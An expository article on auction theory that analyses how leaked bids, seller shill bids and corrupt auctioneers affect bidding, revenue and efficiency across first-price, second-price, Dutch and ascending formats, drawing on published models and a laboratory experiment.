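# Early Disclosure of Bids: How Sellers and Insiders Exploit It, and Which Auction Formats Resist It

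## Auction formats and who can learn a bid early

An auction is a sale in which the buyers' bids decide who gets the item and at what price. Governments auction timber, oil leases, radio frequencies and bonds, and search engines auction advertising space. In procurement auctions, suppliers bid for a contract and the lowest bid wins. Economists use auction theory to predict how people will bid under a given set of rules, and they usually assume that nobody can act on a bid before the bidding is over.

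That assumption often fails. A bidder may learn a rival's bid before choosing their own, even though the rules call for sealed or simultaneous bids. This is called a leak. The seller may read the bids and then place a shill bid, a fake bid meant to push up the price. Or the agent who runs the sale may use what they know, for the seller's benefit or their own. The damage depends mostly on the price rule, which determines whose bid sets the amount the winner pays.

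### The four formats

Most auction theory concerns four ways of selling a single item. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the background paper to that year's economics prize, describes each one and where people use it.

In a first-price auction, every bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Companies and public bodies buy goods and services this way, and governments use it to allocate mining leases. In a second-price auction, the highest sealed bid also wins, but the winner pays only the second-highest bid. Economists also call this a Vickrey auction, after William Vickrey, who analyzed it in 1961, but *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces its use back to nineteenth-century stamp dealing.

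The other two formats are open. In an ascending (or English) auction, the price rises until one bidder is left, and that bidder pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. Most online sales of single items work roughly like this. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until someone accepts it. The Aalsmeer flower auction in the Netherlands sells around 20 million flowers a day this way. *Auction Theory* (Klemperer, 1999) describes the buyers there sitting at desks with buzzers, facing an electronic clock that shows how far the price has fallen, with the flowers going to the first buyer to buzz.

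For a bidder choosing a strategy, the four formats reduce to two. A bidder in a Dutch auction must choose a price at which to buzz, and until then learns only that nobody has buzzed yet. A first-price bidder makes the same choice with the same information, so *Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham) treats the two formats as strategically equivalent. In an ascending auction, the sensible plan is to stay in until the price reaches what the item is worth to you. The item then goes to the bidder who values it most, at the runner-up's value, as in a second-price auction.

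First-price and Dutch auctions are strategically equivalent only if sealed bids stay sealed. A first-price bid may sit in an envelope or on a server for days, where someone can read it, whereas the first bid in a Dutch auction ends the sale, leaving no time for anyone to use it.

### Private values and the bids they lead to

In the standard model, each bidder has a private value, which is what the item is worth to them. Only that bidder knows it, and it doesn't depend on what others know. The values are drawn independently from one distribution, which everybody knows. Bidders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average profit.

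Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, gives two reasons why one bidder may not know another's value. Tastes differ, so nobody else can tell how much a particular buyer enjoys looking at a painting. A buyer may also have private information about quality, such as whether the painting is an old master or a copy. Private values allow only for differences in taste, so a bidder who sees a rival's bid early learns only the amount to beat. Where quality is in doubt, the bidder also learns something about the item, which may change what they are willing to pay. The Academy calls the independent private-values setting rare in practice, since it leaves out anything with an important resale value, so the results below are a baseline for judging messier cases.

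Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction each have a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely (the uniform distribution). Bidding one's full value guarantees a profit of zero, so both bid less. How much less each should bid depends on what the other does.

Suppose the rival bids half their value. A bidder with value v who bids b then wins whenever half the rival's value is below b, in other words whenever the rival's value is below 2b. With uniform values the probability of that is 2b. (No bid above 1/2 makes sense, because the rival never bids more than that.) Winning earns v − b, so the expected profit is

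(v − b) × 2b = 2vb − 2b².

The slope of this expression in b is 2v − 4b, which is zero at b = v/2. The best reply to a rival who bids half their value is therefore to do the same. If both bidders do this, neither gains by changing alone, so it is an equilibrium. For example, a bidder with a value of 0.8 who bids 0.4 wins 80% of the time and earns 0.4 per win, for an average of 0.32. A bid of 0.3 wins 60% of the time and earns 0.5 per win, for an average of 0.30. A bid of 0.5 always wins but earns only 0.3.

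With n bidders, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n of one's value, so with ten bidders, each bids 90% of what the item is worth to them. A leaked bid lets others exploit the gap between value and bid, which is widest when there are few bidders.

In a second-price auction, you don't need to guess what your rivals will bid. The winner pays the highest rival bid, so your own bid affects only whether you win. If the item is worth 0.6 to you and the highest rival bid is 0.5, bidding 0.6 wins and earns you 0.1. Any other bid above 0.5 would win at the same price, and a bid below 0.5 would lose the auction and the profit. If the highest rival bid is 0.7, bidding 0.6 loses, but winning would mean paying 0.7 for something worth 0.6. No bid does better than your true value, whatever your rivals do, so the auction is strategy-proof.

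The two price rules bring in the same revenue on average. The higher of two uniform draws between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, and the lower averages 1/3. The second-price auction sells at the lower value, so its expected revenue is 1/3. The first-price auction sells at half the higher value, which also averages 1/3. The revenue equivalence theorem generalizes this result. Under the model's assumptions, any two auctions earn the same on average if they always give the item to the highest-value bidder and leave no expected profit to a bidder with the lowest possible value.

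The two formats yield equal revenue only on average, though. With values of 0.8 and 0.6, the first-price auction yields 0.40 and the second-price auction 0.60; with values of 0.8 and 0.2, they yield 0.40 and 0.20. Even the averages can differ. Risk-averse bidders bid more in a first-price auction, as Klemperer explains, because a slightly higher bid gives them some insurance against losing. When bidders draw their values from different distributions, the first-price auction can also give the item to a bidder who does not value it most, even if all bids stay sealed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also cites laboratory experiments in which revenue equivalence failed, and one in which subjects found their best strategy more easily in an ascending auction than in a sealed second-price one.

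### Virtual value and the reserve price

A seller can beat 1/3 by refusing to sell too cheaply. The lowest price at which the seller will sell is the reserve price, and the right level for it comes out of Myerson's solution to a larger problem. He looked for the optimal auction, the one with the highest expected revenue among those that bidders will join and play as intended. His answer turns on a quantity now known as the virtual value of a bidder:

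v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

Here F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is v or less, and f(v) is the density, which measures how concentrated values are near v.

The formula is easier to understand with a single buyer and a posted price. Lowering the price slightly wins extra sales to buyers whose value lies just under the old price, but it loses a little money on every sale that would have happened anyway. The virtual value is what an extra sale brings in minus that loss. Klemperer calls it marginal revenue, the name for the same quantity in monopoly theory. In the private-values model, an auction's expected revenue equals the winner's expected virtual value if a bidder with the lowest possible value expects no profit.

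If values are uniform between 0 and 1, then F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so the virtual value is v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1. This is negative for values below 1/2. Selling to a bidder with such a value brings in some money but lowers average revenue, because the chance of getting the item cheaply lets higher-value bidders pay less. The optimal reserve is therefore 1/2, where the virtual value is zero. In Myerson's example, values run from 0 to 100, a bidder with value t has a virtual value of 2t − 100, and the reserve is 50.

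In the two-bidder second-price auction, a reserve of 1/2 raises expected revenue from about 0.33 to about 0.42. A quarter of the time both values are below 1/2 and the item stays unsold. Half the time exactly one bidder's value is above 1/2, and that bidder pays the reserve. In the remaining quarter both values are above it, and the winner pays the lower one, which averages 2/3. Expected revenue is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12. The drawback is that one time in four the seller keeps an item that both bidders wanted and the seller has no use for. When bidders' values come from the same distribution and the virtual value rises with v, as it does here, the same reserve makes all four formats optimal.

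All this assumes that the seller announces the reserve before seeing any bids and sticks to it. A seller who reads the bids first could set the reserve based on them. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a trade newsletter's account of online advertising auctions in which intermediaries raised the price floor after the bids had come in.

### Who sees a bid, and what they can still change

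Anyone evaluating an auction should first list who can see a bid before the close and what each of those people can still change.

A rival who learns a bid early can change their own. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, 2026) gives several examples of where this can happen: online auctions in which a participant listens in on network traffic, financial markets in which some traders have faster connections than others, and blockchains, where pending transactions are visible until the next batch is processed. The seller cannot alter a real bid but can add a shill bid, change the reserve price or disclose a bid to someone else. The seller's agent, who may be an auctioneer, an official or a piece of software, can often do all of this and also act for their own gain. Akbarpour and Li describe a middleman working on a 10% commission between one seller and one buyer.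 The seller names a price, the middleman quotes the buyer a higher one, and if the buyer accepts, the middleman keeps the difference.

*Private From Whom?* (2025) compares how much the auctioneer learns in each of the four formats. In a first-price auction, the auctioneer sees every bid, including the losing ones, whereas a Dutch auction stops at the first acceptance, so the losers never reveal the bids they intended to make. In a second-price auction with truthful bidding, the auctioneer learns every bidder's value. The auctioneer learns strictly less in an ascending auction, because it stops once the runner-up quits and the winner never has to reveal their limit. Proxy bidding removes that protection. A bidder who leaves a maximum with eBay's automatic bidding system has in effect submitted a sealed second-price bid, which someone who breaks into the server can read.

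In *On Cheating in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Porter and Shoham (2004) classify cheating by who cheats, a bidder or the seller, and by the price rule, first-price or second-price. They assume that the auctioneer is honest and separate from the seller. The table shows their four cases for two bidders with values of 0.8 and 0.6 and no reserve. The honest bids are 0.40 and 0.30 in the first-price auction, and 0.80 and 0.60 in the second-price auction.

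| | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest result** | 0.8 bidder wins, pays 0.40 | 0.8 bidder wins, pays 0.60 |
| **A rival sees the bids** | 0.6 bidder wins, pays 0.41 | No profitable change |
| **The seller sees the bids** | No profitable change | 0.8 bidder wins, pays 0.79 |

In a first-price auction, a leaked bid can hurt either the seller or the rival bidder, depending on who sees it. If the bidder with value 0.6 sees the rival's bid of 0.40, they can bid 0.41 and win, for a profit of 0.19. The item then goes to them even though the rival values it at 0.8. The seller receives 0.01 more than without the leak and has no reason to suspect a leak from the price. If the bidder with value 0.8 instead sees the rival's bid of 0.30, they can bid 0.31. They would have won anyway, but the seller receives 0.09 less.

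In the second-price auction, the seller reads both bids and enters a shill bid of 0.79. The bidder who values the item most still wins, but pays 0.79 instead of 0.60 and keeps a profit of 0.01 instead of the 0.20 an honest sale would have left. The winner sees nothing that reveals the shill bid. Akbarpour and Li point out that when a bidder bids $100 and pays $99, there is an innocent explanation, since the second-highest bid might really have been $99. They also cite a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail-in bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

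A seller can sometimes overcharge the winner even when the lower bids are hidden from it. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (2026) considers second-price auctions in which the seller questions bidders privately, under rules with no element of chance, and never learns how far the losing values lie below the price. In these auctions, the first informative question must reveal whether some bidder has the highest possible value, which in some cases lets the seller raise the winner's payment undetected.

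All these figures hold the honest bids fixed, and bidders who expect a leak or a cheating seller may bid differently from the start.

The remaining two cases are harmless, at least in the basic model. A seller who sees bids of 0.40 and 0.30 in a first-price auction can add a fake bid of 0.35, but this changes nothing because the winner pays their own bid. A fake bid of 0.45 wins, leaving the seller with the item and no money. The seller can double the top bid to learn that the bidder values the item at 0.80. But in Porter and Shoham's setting, the seller cannot use this information, because bids are final and the seller cannot ask the winner for more.

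A bidder who sees the other bid in a second-price auction gains nothing either. The 0.6 bidder would have to pay 0.80 to win, a loss of 0.20. The 0.8 bidder pays 0.60 whether or not they knew the other bid in advance. However, a 0.6 bidder who knows of the 0.80 bid could raise their own to 0.79 without any risk of winning, making the other bidder pay 0.19 more. Bidders in the model wouldn't do this, because they care only about their own profit from this one sale, but a firm that expects to meet the same competitor at the next auction might.

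The classification also leaves out people who act together. An auctioneer who takes bribes can let a favored bidder change a bid after the others are in. A seller who gains nothing from reading first-price bids may still gain by leaking them. *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (2026) finds that this depends on how many bidders are fast enough to respond. The seller has no incentive to leak if all bidders are equally fast, or if only one has a last look at the others' bids. The seller generally does have an incentive when two or more bidders are faster than the rest, because they must outbid each other, whereas a single fast bidder need only bid slightly more than the leaked bid.

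## When a rival bidder sees the bids

The 0.6 bidder who won with 0.41 faced a rival who did not suspect a leak. When bidders expect leaks, the cost also depends on how they respond to the risk.

### A leak in a first-price auction

*Auctions with Leaks about Early Bids* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues, 2021) solves the simplest case. Two bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first submits a bid, which the second may see before bidding, and both know the probability that the second sees it. Ties go to the second bidder, so matching the first bid is enough to win.

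Suppose the second bidder always sees the first bid. If it is below their own value, they match it and win. If it is above, they bid something lower and lose. The first bidder therefore wins only when the second bidder's value is below their bid b, which has probability b. With a value of v, their expected profit is

(v − b) × b = vb − b².

The derivative with respect to b is v − 2b, which is zero at b = v/2, so the first bidder still bids half their value, as they would without a leak.

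The price is then half the first bidder's value, v, whoever wins, because the second bidder pays the same amount when they match the first bid. Since v averages 1/2, revenue averages 1/4 instead of 1/3. The lower-value bidder wins whenever the second bidder's value is between v/2 and v, which happens with probability v/2, or 1/4 on average.

The first bidder wins with probability v/2 and earns v/2 when they win, so their expected gain is v²/4. Since v² averages 1/3, this gain averages 1/12, half of the 1/6 they would expect in an honest auction.

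If the second bidder's value v is above 1/2, they always win, because the first bidder never bids more than 1/2. They pay 1/4 on average, so their expected gain is v − 1/4. If v is below 1/2, they win with probability 2v and gain v/2 on average when they win, so their expected gain is v². Averaged over all values of v, the two cases contribute 1/4 and 1/24, for a total expected gain of 7/24.

| | No leak | Second bidder always sees the first bid |
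|---|---|---|
| Seller's revenue | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| First bidder's expected gain | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Second bidder's expected gain | 1/6 | 7/24 |
| Chance that the lower-value bidder wins | 0 | 1/4 |

The second bidder gains 1/8 from the leak, while the seller and the first bidder lose 1/12 each. The net loss is 1/24, because the item sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less.

The seller loses money only on sales that the second bidder would have won anyway. In those sales, the leak lets the second bidder pay half the first bidder's value, which is lower, instead of half their own. When the leak changes who wins, the seller receives the same price as before, and the first bidder loses out.

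If the leak happens only with probability p, all these effects are multiplied by p, so revenue is 1/3 − p/12. Fischer and colleagues also study risk-averse bidders. In their standard case, where both bidders have the same constant relative risk aversion, each bids more than half their value, but the fraction of value they bid still does not depend on p.

### Why honest bids can stay the same

Porter and Shoham show that when n bidders have uniformly distributed values, an honest bidder should bid (n − 1)/n of their value, however likely the others are to cheat. In their model, each bidder cheats with some probability, independently of the others. A cheater looks at the other bids before bidding, and if several people cheat, they keep outbidding each other until only one still wants the item. An honest bidder therefore has to beat the bid of every honest rival and the full value of every cheater.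 Bidding more would win back some of the chances lost to cheaters, but with uniformly distributed values the gain doesn't justify the higher price.

With uniform values, a bidder's best bid is the same whether the rival is honest or cheats, because cheating halves both the cost and the benefit of raising the bid. Suppose one of two bidders bids 0.40. An honest rival bids half their value, so 0.40 beats any rival with a value below 0.80. A cheating rival will pay up to their full value, so 0.40 beats only those with values below 0.40. The chance of winning is half as large, which halves the expected cost of raising the bid, since the bidder pays the increase only when they win. The benefit also halves, because an extra 0.01 overtakes honest rivals with values in a range 0.02 wide, but cheating rivals in a range only 0.01 wide.

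Porter and Shoham prove the stronger result that bidding (n − 1)/n of one's value is the best reply whenever every rival bids at least that share of their own value, even if some bid more than the item is worth to them. An honest bidder in this setting therefore doesn't have to estimate how likely a leak is. The same robustness holds when F(v), the probability that a value is v or less, is any power of v.

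For other distributions the response depends on F(v)/f(v), where f(v) is the density. Facing one certain cheater, an honest bidder does best to choose b so that

v − b = F(b)/f(b),

which means that this ratio is the amount they take off their value. Porter and Shoham compare the best reply to rivals who all bid their full values with the bid in an ordinary first-price auction. Provided the ratio rises with v, honest bidders raise their bids if it curves upward (is convex), leave them alone if it is a straight line and lower them if it curves downward (is concave).

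In their examples, the threat of cheating can raise or lower an honest bidder's bid. If F(v) = (3v − v²)/2, low values are more common than high ones and the ratio is convex. With two bidders, someone with a value of 1 bids 0.417 in an honest auction and 0.451 against a rival who is certain to cheat. If F(v) = (v² + v)/2, high values are more common, the ratio is concave, and the same bidder's bid falls from 0.583 to 0.577. Both changes are small compared with the direct effect of the leak.

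Porter and Shoham put the seller's loss at 12% of expected revenue when there are two bidders with uniform values and each cheats half the time. A quarter of the time neither bidder cheats, and revenue averages 1/3. Half the time exactly one cheats, and it averages 1/4. The other quarter of the time both cheat and bid each other up to the lower of the two values, and it again averages 1/3. The overall average is 7/24, which is 12.5% below 1/3. The loss falls to 4% with five bidders, 1.8% with ten and 0.17% with a hundred.

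For a given number of bidders, the seller loses most when each bidder cheats half the time, because this tends to leave some bidders informed and others not. If all the bidders see each other's bids, competition between them restores the price.

### One favored bidder

In procurement, a more likely problem is an official with a long-standing relationship with one firm. Arozamena and Weinschelbaum (2004), in *The Effect of Corruption on Bidding Behavior in First-Price Auctions*, assume that the auctioneer may have agreed beforehand to show one bidder all the others' bids and let that bidder revise its own, up or down. The honest bidders assign probability p to such a deal.

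A bidder judging whether a rival is favored should take into account that nobody has approached them. If there are two bidders and the auctioneer is corrupt half the time, a bidder who has received no offer should put the chance that their rival is favored at 1/3 rather than 1/2, because a corrupt auctioneer might well have approached them instead.

As Porter and Shoham's condition suggests, honest bids rise with p if F/f is convex, fall if it is concave and stay the same if it is linear. (The draft's formal proposition has the direction backwards, but its introduction has it right.) The ratio is convex for the exponential, logistic, Laplace and Pareto distributions, and for the normal distribution except more than six standard deviations below the mean. So with most of the standard distributions, honest bidders bid more aggressively when they suspect a favored rival.

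This rarely makes up for the seller's loss. Arozamena and Weinschelbaum show that revenue still falls whenever the virtual value rises with v. An honest first-price auction then earns the most of any auction that always sells the item, because the bidder with the highest virtual value always wins. The favored bidder sometimes wins without having the highest value, which lowers the winner's average virtual value.

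They find an exception when there are two bidders whose values follow a particular Pareto distribution. Revenue rises from 3 without corruption to 3.74 when corruption is certain, because honest bidders bid much more aggressively. But extremely high values are common enough under that distribution to make the average value infinite, so although the example proves that revenue can rise, it gives a seller little reason to expect that.

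With n bidders and values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, a single favored bidder reduces the seller's expected revenue by a fraction 1/n², which is 25% with two bidders, 4% with five and 1% with ten. The price is always the highest honest bid, because the favored bidder either matches it or lets it win. Honest bidders bid (n − 1)/n of their values, and the highest of their n − 1 values averages (n − 1)/n, so expected revenue is ((n − 1)/n)². In an honest auction, it would be (n − 1)/(n + 1).

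Honest bidders are always worse off than in a clean auction. The favored bidder and the auctioneer together are always better off, even when honest bidders respond aggressively, so there is always a gain that could fund a bribe. Because honest bidders never bid their full values, the favored bidder pays less and wins more often than in a second-price auction against the same people. That second-price auction would give the favored bidder the same expected profit as a clean first-price auction.

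### The right of first refusal

Some sellers openly grant the same advantage through a right of first refusal, which lets one named party match the best offer that anyone else makes. Arozamena and Weinschelbaum point out that this is the case p = 1 of their model, where everyone knows who the favored bidder is. Such rights are common in professional sports. Firms also grant them to preferred suppliers, and partnerships give them to existing partners when someone sells a stake.

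In the two-bidder example, the right is worth 1/8 to the holder and costs the seller 1/12. If the seller charges a price between those amounts, the seller and the holder both gain, while the other bidder loses 1/12.

However, 1/8 is only an average over the holder's possible values. A holder who knows the item is worth 0.2 to them would gain just 0.02 from the right, while one with a value of 1 would gain 0.25, and the seller can't tell them apart. A seller who can deal with both bidders before they learn their values would also earn more by charging each of them 1/6 to enter an ordinary auction, which would bring in 2/3 in total, everything the sale is worth. The case for selling the right is therefore strongest when the seller can bargain in advance with only one party, such as an existing partner.

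A buyer may also grant the right because it wants to keep a reliable supplier and will accept some revenue loss to do so. With several outside bidders that loss can be small, since it falls with the square of the number of bidders. An open right is also fairer than a secret leak in that the other bidders know what they face, and any payment for the privilege goes to the seller instead of a corrupt agent.

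However, in the two-bidder case, the item goes to the lower-value bidder a quarter of the time, and the outsider's expected profit is halved. The lower profit can deter the outsider from bidding if taking part is expensive. Suppose it costs the outsider 0.1 to investigate the item and prepare a bid. They would enter an ordinary auction, where they expect to earn 0.167, but not one with a right of first refusal, where they expect 0.083. Without a reserve price, the holder then gets the item for nothing. Arozamena and Weinschelbaum assume that taking part is free, so their revenue results don't account for this risk. A seller considering such a right should first consider whether anyone else would still bid.

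### A second-price auction: the loser sets the price

Arozamena and Weinschelbaum conclude that leaks have no effect in the second-price auction because it is strategy-proof. Fischer and colleagues agree that truthful bidding remains an equilibrium but show that it is no longer the only plausible one.

The earlier bidder, who has a value of 0.60 and sees a bid of 0.80, earns zero from any losing bid, but that bid decides what the winner pays. They can bid a truthful 0.60, push the price up to 0.79 or bid zero, which gives the winner the item for free. Seeing the 0.80 bid removes the risk of winning at a loss by bidding 0.79 and the risk of missing a bargain by bidding zero.

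Suppose values are uniformly distributed and the first bidder's bid leaks with probability p. A first bidder with value v should bid v/(1 + p) if they expect a spiteful rival, who would bid just below them. If they expect a cooperative rival, who would bid zero, they should bid above their own value, at v/(1 − p), in the hope of winning for free. This is risky because, without a leak, the rival bids truthfully and the first bidder may pay more than the item is worth to them. The table gives the expected outcomes when a leak happens half the time.

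| | First bidder's bid | First bidder's gain | Second bidder's gain | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First-price** | v/2 | 0.125 | 0.229 | 0.292 |
| **Second-price, truthful** | v | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| **Second-price, spiteful** | 2v/3 | 0.111 | 0.241 | 0.296 |
| **Second-price, cooperative** | 2v, or at least 1 if v is above 1/2 | 0.292 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

Revenue in the spiteful equilibrium is never below first-price revenue, and the two are equal when a leak is certain, because the first bidder then pays their own bid whenever they win. But revenue in the cooperative equilibrium is 1/3 − p²/3, which falls below first-price revenue once p exceeds 1/4 and reaches zero when p is 1.

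The truthful equilibrium is simple, and the cooperative one gives the two bidders the highest combined payoff. The spiteful equilibrium is best for the second bidder, because the first bidder responds to spite by lowering their bids. A second bidder therefore benefits from a reputation for spite, and one who has it would gain from spying. Similarly, a first bidder facing a known cooperator would gain from leaking their own inflated bid. In the truthful equilibrium, neither bidder has a reason to arrange a leak.

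Fischer and colleagues note that even a tiny cost of bidding would make the cooperative outcome more likely. A bidder who sees that they can't win stays away, and the winner pays the reserve price. A seller who expects leaks in a second-price auction should therefore set a reserve, since losing bidders can't bring the price below it by staying away.

The analysis also applies to ascending auctions in which bidders set their limits beforehand, for instance because a board has to approve the spending. A competitor who learns a rival's limit can then decide how far to push up the price.

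### What people did in the laboratory

Theory doesn't determine which of these equilibria people will play, so Fischer and colleagues ran an experiment with 192 students in Jena, Germany. Half bid in first-price auctions and half in second-price auctions. Participants played 36 rounds in randomly matched pairs, each keeping the role of first or second bidder throughout. Values were drawn uniformly from 20 to 120, and bids could range from 0 to 140. The announced probability of a leak varied between rounds and was 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. In two further treatments, a leak was certain, and chance determined which bidder would see the other's bid. Participants earned €15.41 on average, based on five randomly chosen rounds.

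To collect more data, the experimenters asked the second bidder for two bids whenever a leak was possible, one before seeing the first bidder's bid and one after. A random draw at the end determined whether the leak had happened, and so which bid counted.

In the first-price auctions, informed bidders used the leak much as the theory predicts. When they could profit from winning, they won 619 times out of 633, and in 82% of those wins they bid no more than one unit above the first bid. In the remaining wins they overpaid, giving up almost a third of their possible gain on average. When winning would have meant a loss, only one of 231 bids won.

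First bidders bid about the same however likely a leak was. For most values they bid more than the risk-neutral prediction (about 78 instead of 70 for someone with a value of 120), which Fischer and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. Second bidders' uninformed bids fell slightly as leaks became more likely, perhaps because the chance to revise a bid made people more willing to risk a low one.

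As the probability of a leak rose from 0 to 3/4, the second bidder's average gain rose from 13.1 to 20.6 and the first bidder's fell from 12.3 to 9.0, both in the predicted direction. Revenue fell by 6.0, close to the 6.25 that theory predicts for this range of values. The higher-value bidder won 84% of the time without leaks and 78% of the time at the highest leak probability.

In the second-price auctions, about 25% of the bids from informed bidders who could not profitably win were spiteful, falling within one unit below the first bid. Another 20% were within one unit of the bidder's true value, 16% were cooperative, at one unit or less, and the rest lay in between. The spite was evidently deliberate, because in the first-price auctions, where a losing bid affects nobody, no losing bid came that close to the winning one.

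The second bidders were also fairly consistent. Classified by the strategy their losing bids were closest to on average, 42% were truthful, 37.5% spiteful and 21% cooperative. In an earlier experiment, *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions* (Andreoni, Che and Kim, 2007), some bidders learned their rivals' values instead of their bids. Fischer and colleagues report that this experiment also produced a good deal of spiteful bidding, but not the cooperation seen in their own. They suggest that knowing a rival's value leaves some doubt about whether the rival has outbid you, which makes a very low bid risky.

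Spite and cooperation roughly offset each other. Losing bids averaged about halfway between the lowest possible value and the first bid, as they would if the losing bidders had bid truthfully. The first bidder's best reply to this mixture is to bid truthfully, and on average first bidders did so. As a result, leaks had no clear effect on revenue in second-price auctions.

The next table compares revenue under the two price rules. The differences are the published estimates, and the last column adds them to the first-price averages to approximate revenue in the second-price auction.

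| Leak probability | First-price revenue | Second-price minus first-price | Second-price revenue (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.7 | −6.38 | 52 |
| 1/4 | 56.6 | −1.85 | 55 |
| 1/2 | 53.3 | −3.29 | 50 |
| 3/4 | 52.7 | +0.48 | 53 |

In the point estimates, second-price revenue overtakes first-price revenue somewhere between a leak probability of 1/2 and 3/4. Only the first difference is statistically significant, though, so the second-price auction's lead at 3/4 could easily be chance. Leaving out the first round of each treatment makes the first-price auction's lead at 1/2 significant too.

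It makes sense that the two formats earn equal revenue at a leak probability near 3/4. Overbidding gave the first-price auction a revenue lead of 6.4 units when there was no leak, and a leak that is certain to happen should reduce its revenue by 100/12, or about 8.3 units. If second-price revenue stays constant, the lead disappears at a leak probability of about 0.77. Without overbidding, there would be no lead, and the second-price auction would earn more at any positive leak probability. The crossing point therefore depends on how much bidders overbid and how many losers are spiteful. Both probably differ between students and competing firms. Fischer and colleagues expect more spite between firms that are also rivals outside the auction.

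Two working papers titled *Auctions and Leaks* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues, 2014, 2017) make a stronger case for the second-price auction than the published article does, because they include the two treatments in which a leak was certain. Second-price revenue was higher by 4.18, a significant difference, when each bidder was equally likely to see the other's bid, but by only 0.02 when one bidder had a 3/4 chance of seeing the other's. The published article sets these treatments aside because participants had to act as first and second bidder at the same time, which seems to have changed how they bid.

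The classification of bidders also changed. In 2017 Fischer and colleagues classified 53% of participants as truthful, 27% as spiteful and 20% as cooperative, and the published version has a considerably larger share of spiteful bidders. Both working papers state in their introductions that the cooperative equilibrium earns the seller less than a first-price auction at every leak probability. But by their own formulas, it earns the seller more whenever the probability is above zero and below 1/4.

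## When the seller sees the bids in a second-price auction

A seller who reads the bids in a second-price auction can keep whatever extra the winner pays, whereas a rival who does can hurt the winner but earns nothing directly.

### Raising the price without the winner noticing

A seller who also runs the auction can invent a second-highest bid. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an online ad auction where the top bid is $60 per click and the next is $45. The auctioneer could report the second bid as $55 and keep the extra $10. A seller who relies on an independent auctioneer has to learn the top bid early enough to enter a shill bid before the close. Porter and Shoham imagine a seller doing this by breaking into eBay's server.

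The winner can't tell whether the $55 bid was invented, because a rival might really have made it. If the auctioneer publishes all the bids, or the winner can ask the losers what they bid, someone may discover an invented bid. A shill bid is harder to expose, because it appears in the records like any other bid.

### How suspicion lowers the bids

Bidders who suspect cheating no longer bid their full values. Porter and Shoham assume that the seller cheats with a probability P that every bidder knows. In their model, a cheating seller always charges the winner's full bid and is never caught.

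Take two bidders with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and suppose the rival bids a fraction k of their value. A bidder who bids b then wins with probability b/k. If they win, they pay b when the seller cheats and the rival's bid when the seller is honest. A losing rival's bid averages b/2, so the expected price is Pb + (1 − P)b/2, or (1 + P)b/2. For a bidder with value v, the expected profit is

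(b/k) × (v − (1 + P)b/2).

The slope of this expression in b is zero at b = v/(1 + P). This bid doesn't depend on k, so if both bidders bid this way, neither gains by changing alone. Fischer and colleagues derive the same bid for someone facing a spiteful rival who, after a leak, bids just below them. In both cases the winner faces a known chance of paying their own bid.

With n bidders, each bids

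(n − 1)/(n − 1 + P)

of their value. For other distributions of values, Porter and Shoham's equilibrium bid is

v − ∫₀ᵛ F(x)^((n−1)/P) dx / F(v)^((n−1)/P),

where F(x) is the probability that a value is x or less. This is what someone would bid in an ordinary first-price auction against (n − 1)/P rivals. If the seller cheats half the time, for example, a bidder with one rival should bid as if in a first-price auction with two.

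At P = 0 the auction is an honest second-price auction, and everyone bids their full value. At P = 1 the winner always pays their own bid, so the auction is effectively first-price, and n bidders with uniformly distributed values each bid (n − 1)/n of their value. Small suspicions lower bids disproportionately. With two bidders, bids fall from 100% of value to 91% when P is 0.1, to 67% when it is 0.5 and to 50% when it is 1.

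If the values are 0.8 and 0.6 and P is 0.5, the bids are 0.53 and 0.40. An honest seller receives 0.40, a third less than the 0.60 they would receive if bidders trusted them. A cheating seller receives 0.53. Averaged over all values, an honest seller earns 2/9 and a cheating one earns 4/9. These average 1/3, the same as in an auction without cheating.

Bidders who know P therefore lose nothing on average. They all reduce their bids by the same fraction, so the item still goes to the person who values it most. The cheats' extra profit comes entirely from honest sellers.

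The next table compares an honest seller's loss when P is 0.5 with the loss in a first-price auction where each bidder has a 50% chance of seeing the others' bids.

| Bidders | Bid as a share of value, second-price | Honest seller's loss, second-price | Seller's loss from cheating bidders, first-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 12% |
| 5 | 89% | 11% | 4% |
| 10 | 95% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.17% |

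The loss shrinks as bidders join because the two highest values move closer together, which leaves a cheating seller less to take. They are 1/3 apart on average with two bidders and 1/11 apart with ten. But with any number of bidders, an honest seller loses more from suspicion of cheating alone than a first-price seller loses from bidders who cheat. With two bidders, the losses are equal when P is only 1/7.

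Bidding also becomes more complicated, because truthful bidding is no longer best and bidders have to estimate both P and the competing bids. An advertiser who bids thousands of times may be able to learn how to bid from experience, but someone bidding on a single house can't. *Learning against Non-credible Auctions* (2023) studies this learning problem.

### Why honest sellers avoid the format

If bidders can't tell honest sellers from cheats, an honest seller does better to choose another format. *Two Models of Bid-Taker Cheating in Vickrey Auctions* (Rothkopf and Harstad, 1995) shows this in a model of a single sale. As Porter and Shoham describe it, each seller knows the probability that they will be both able and willing to cheat, while bidders know only how this probability varies among sellers. The seller chooses between a second-price auction and a first-price auction, where the seller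 can't profit from cheating. In equilibrium, only a seller with the highest possible probability of cheating would choose the second-price auction.

Porter and Shoham's formula makes it possible to work through an example. With two uniform bidders who expect cheating with probability P, a seller whose own probability is q earns

1/3 × (1 + q)/(1 + P)

on average. A first-price auction earns 1/3, so the second-price auction is better only for sellers who are more likely to cheat than bidders expect.

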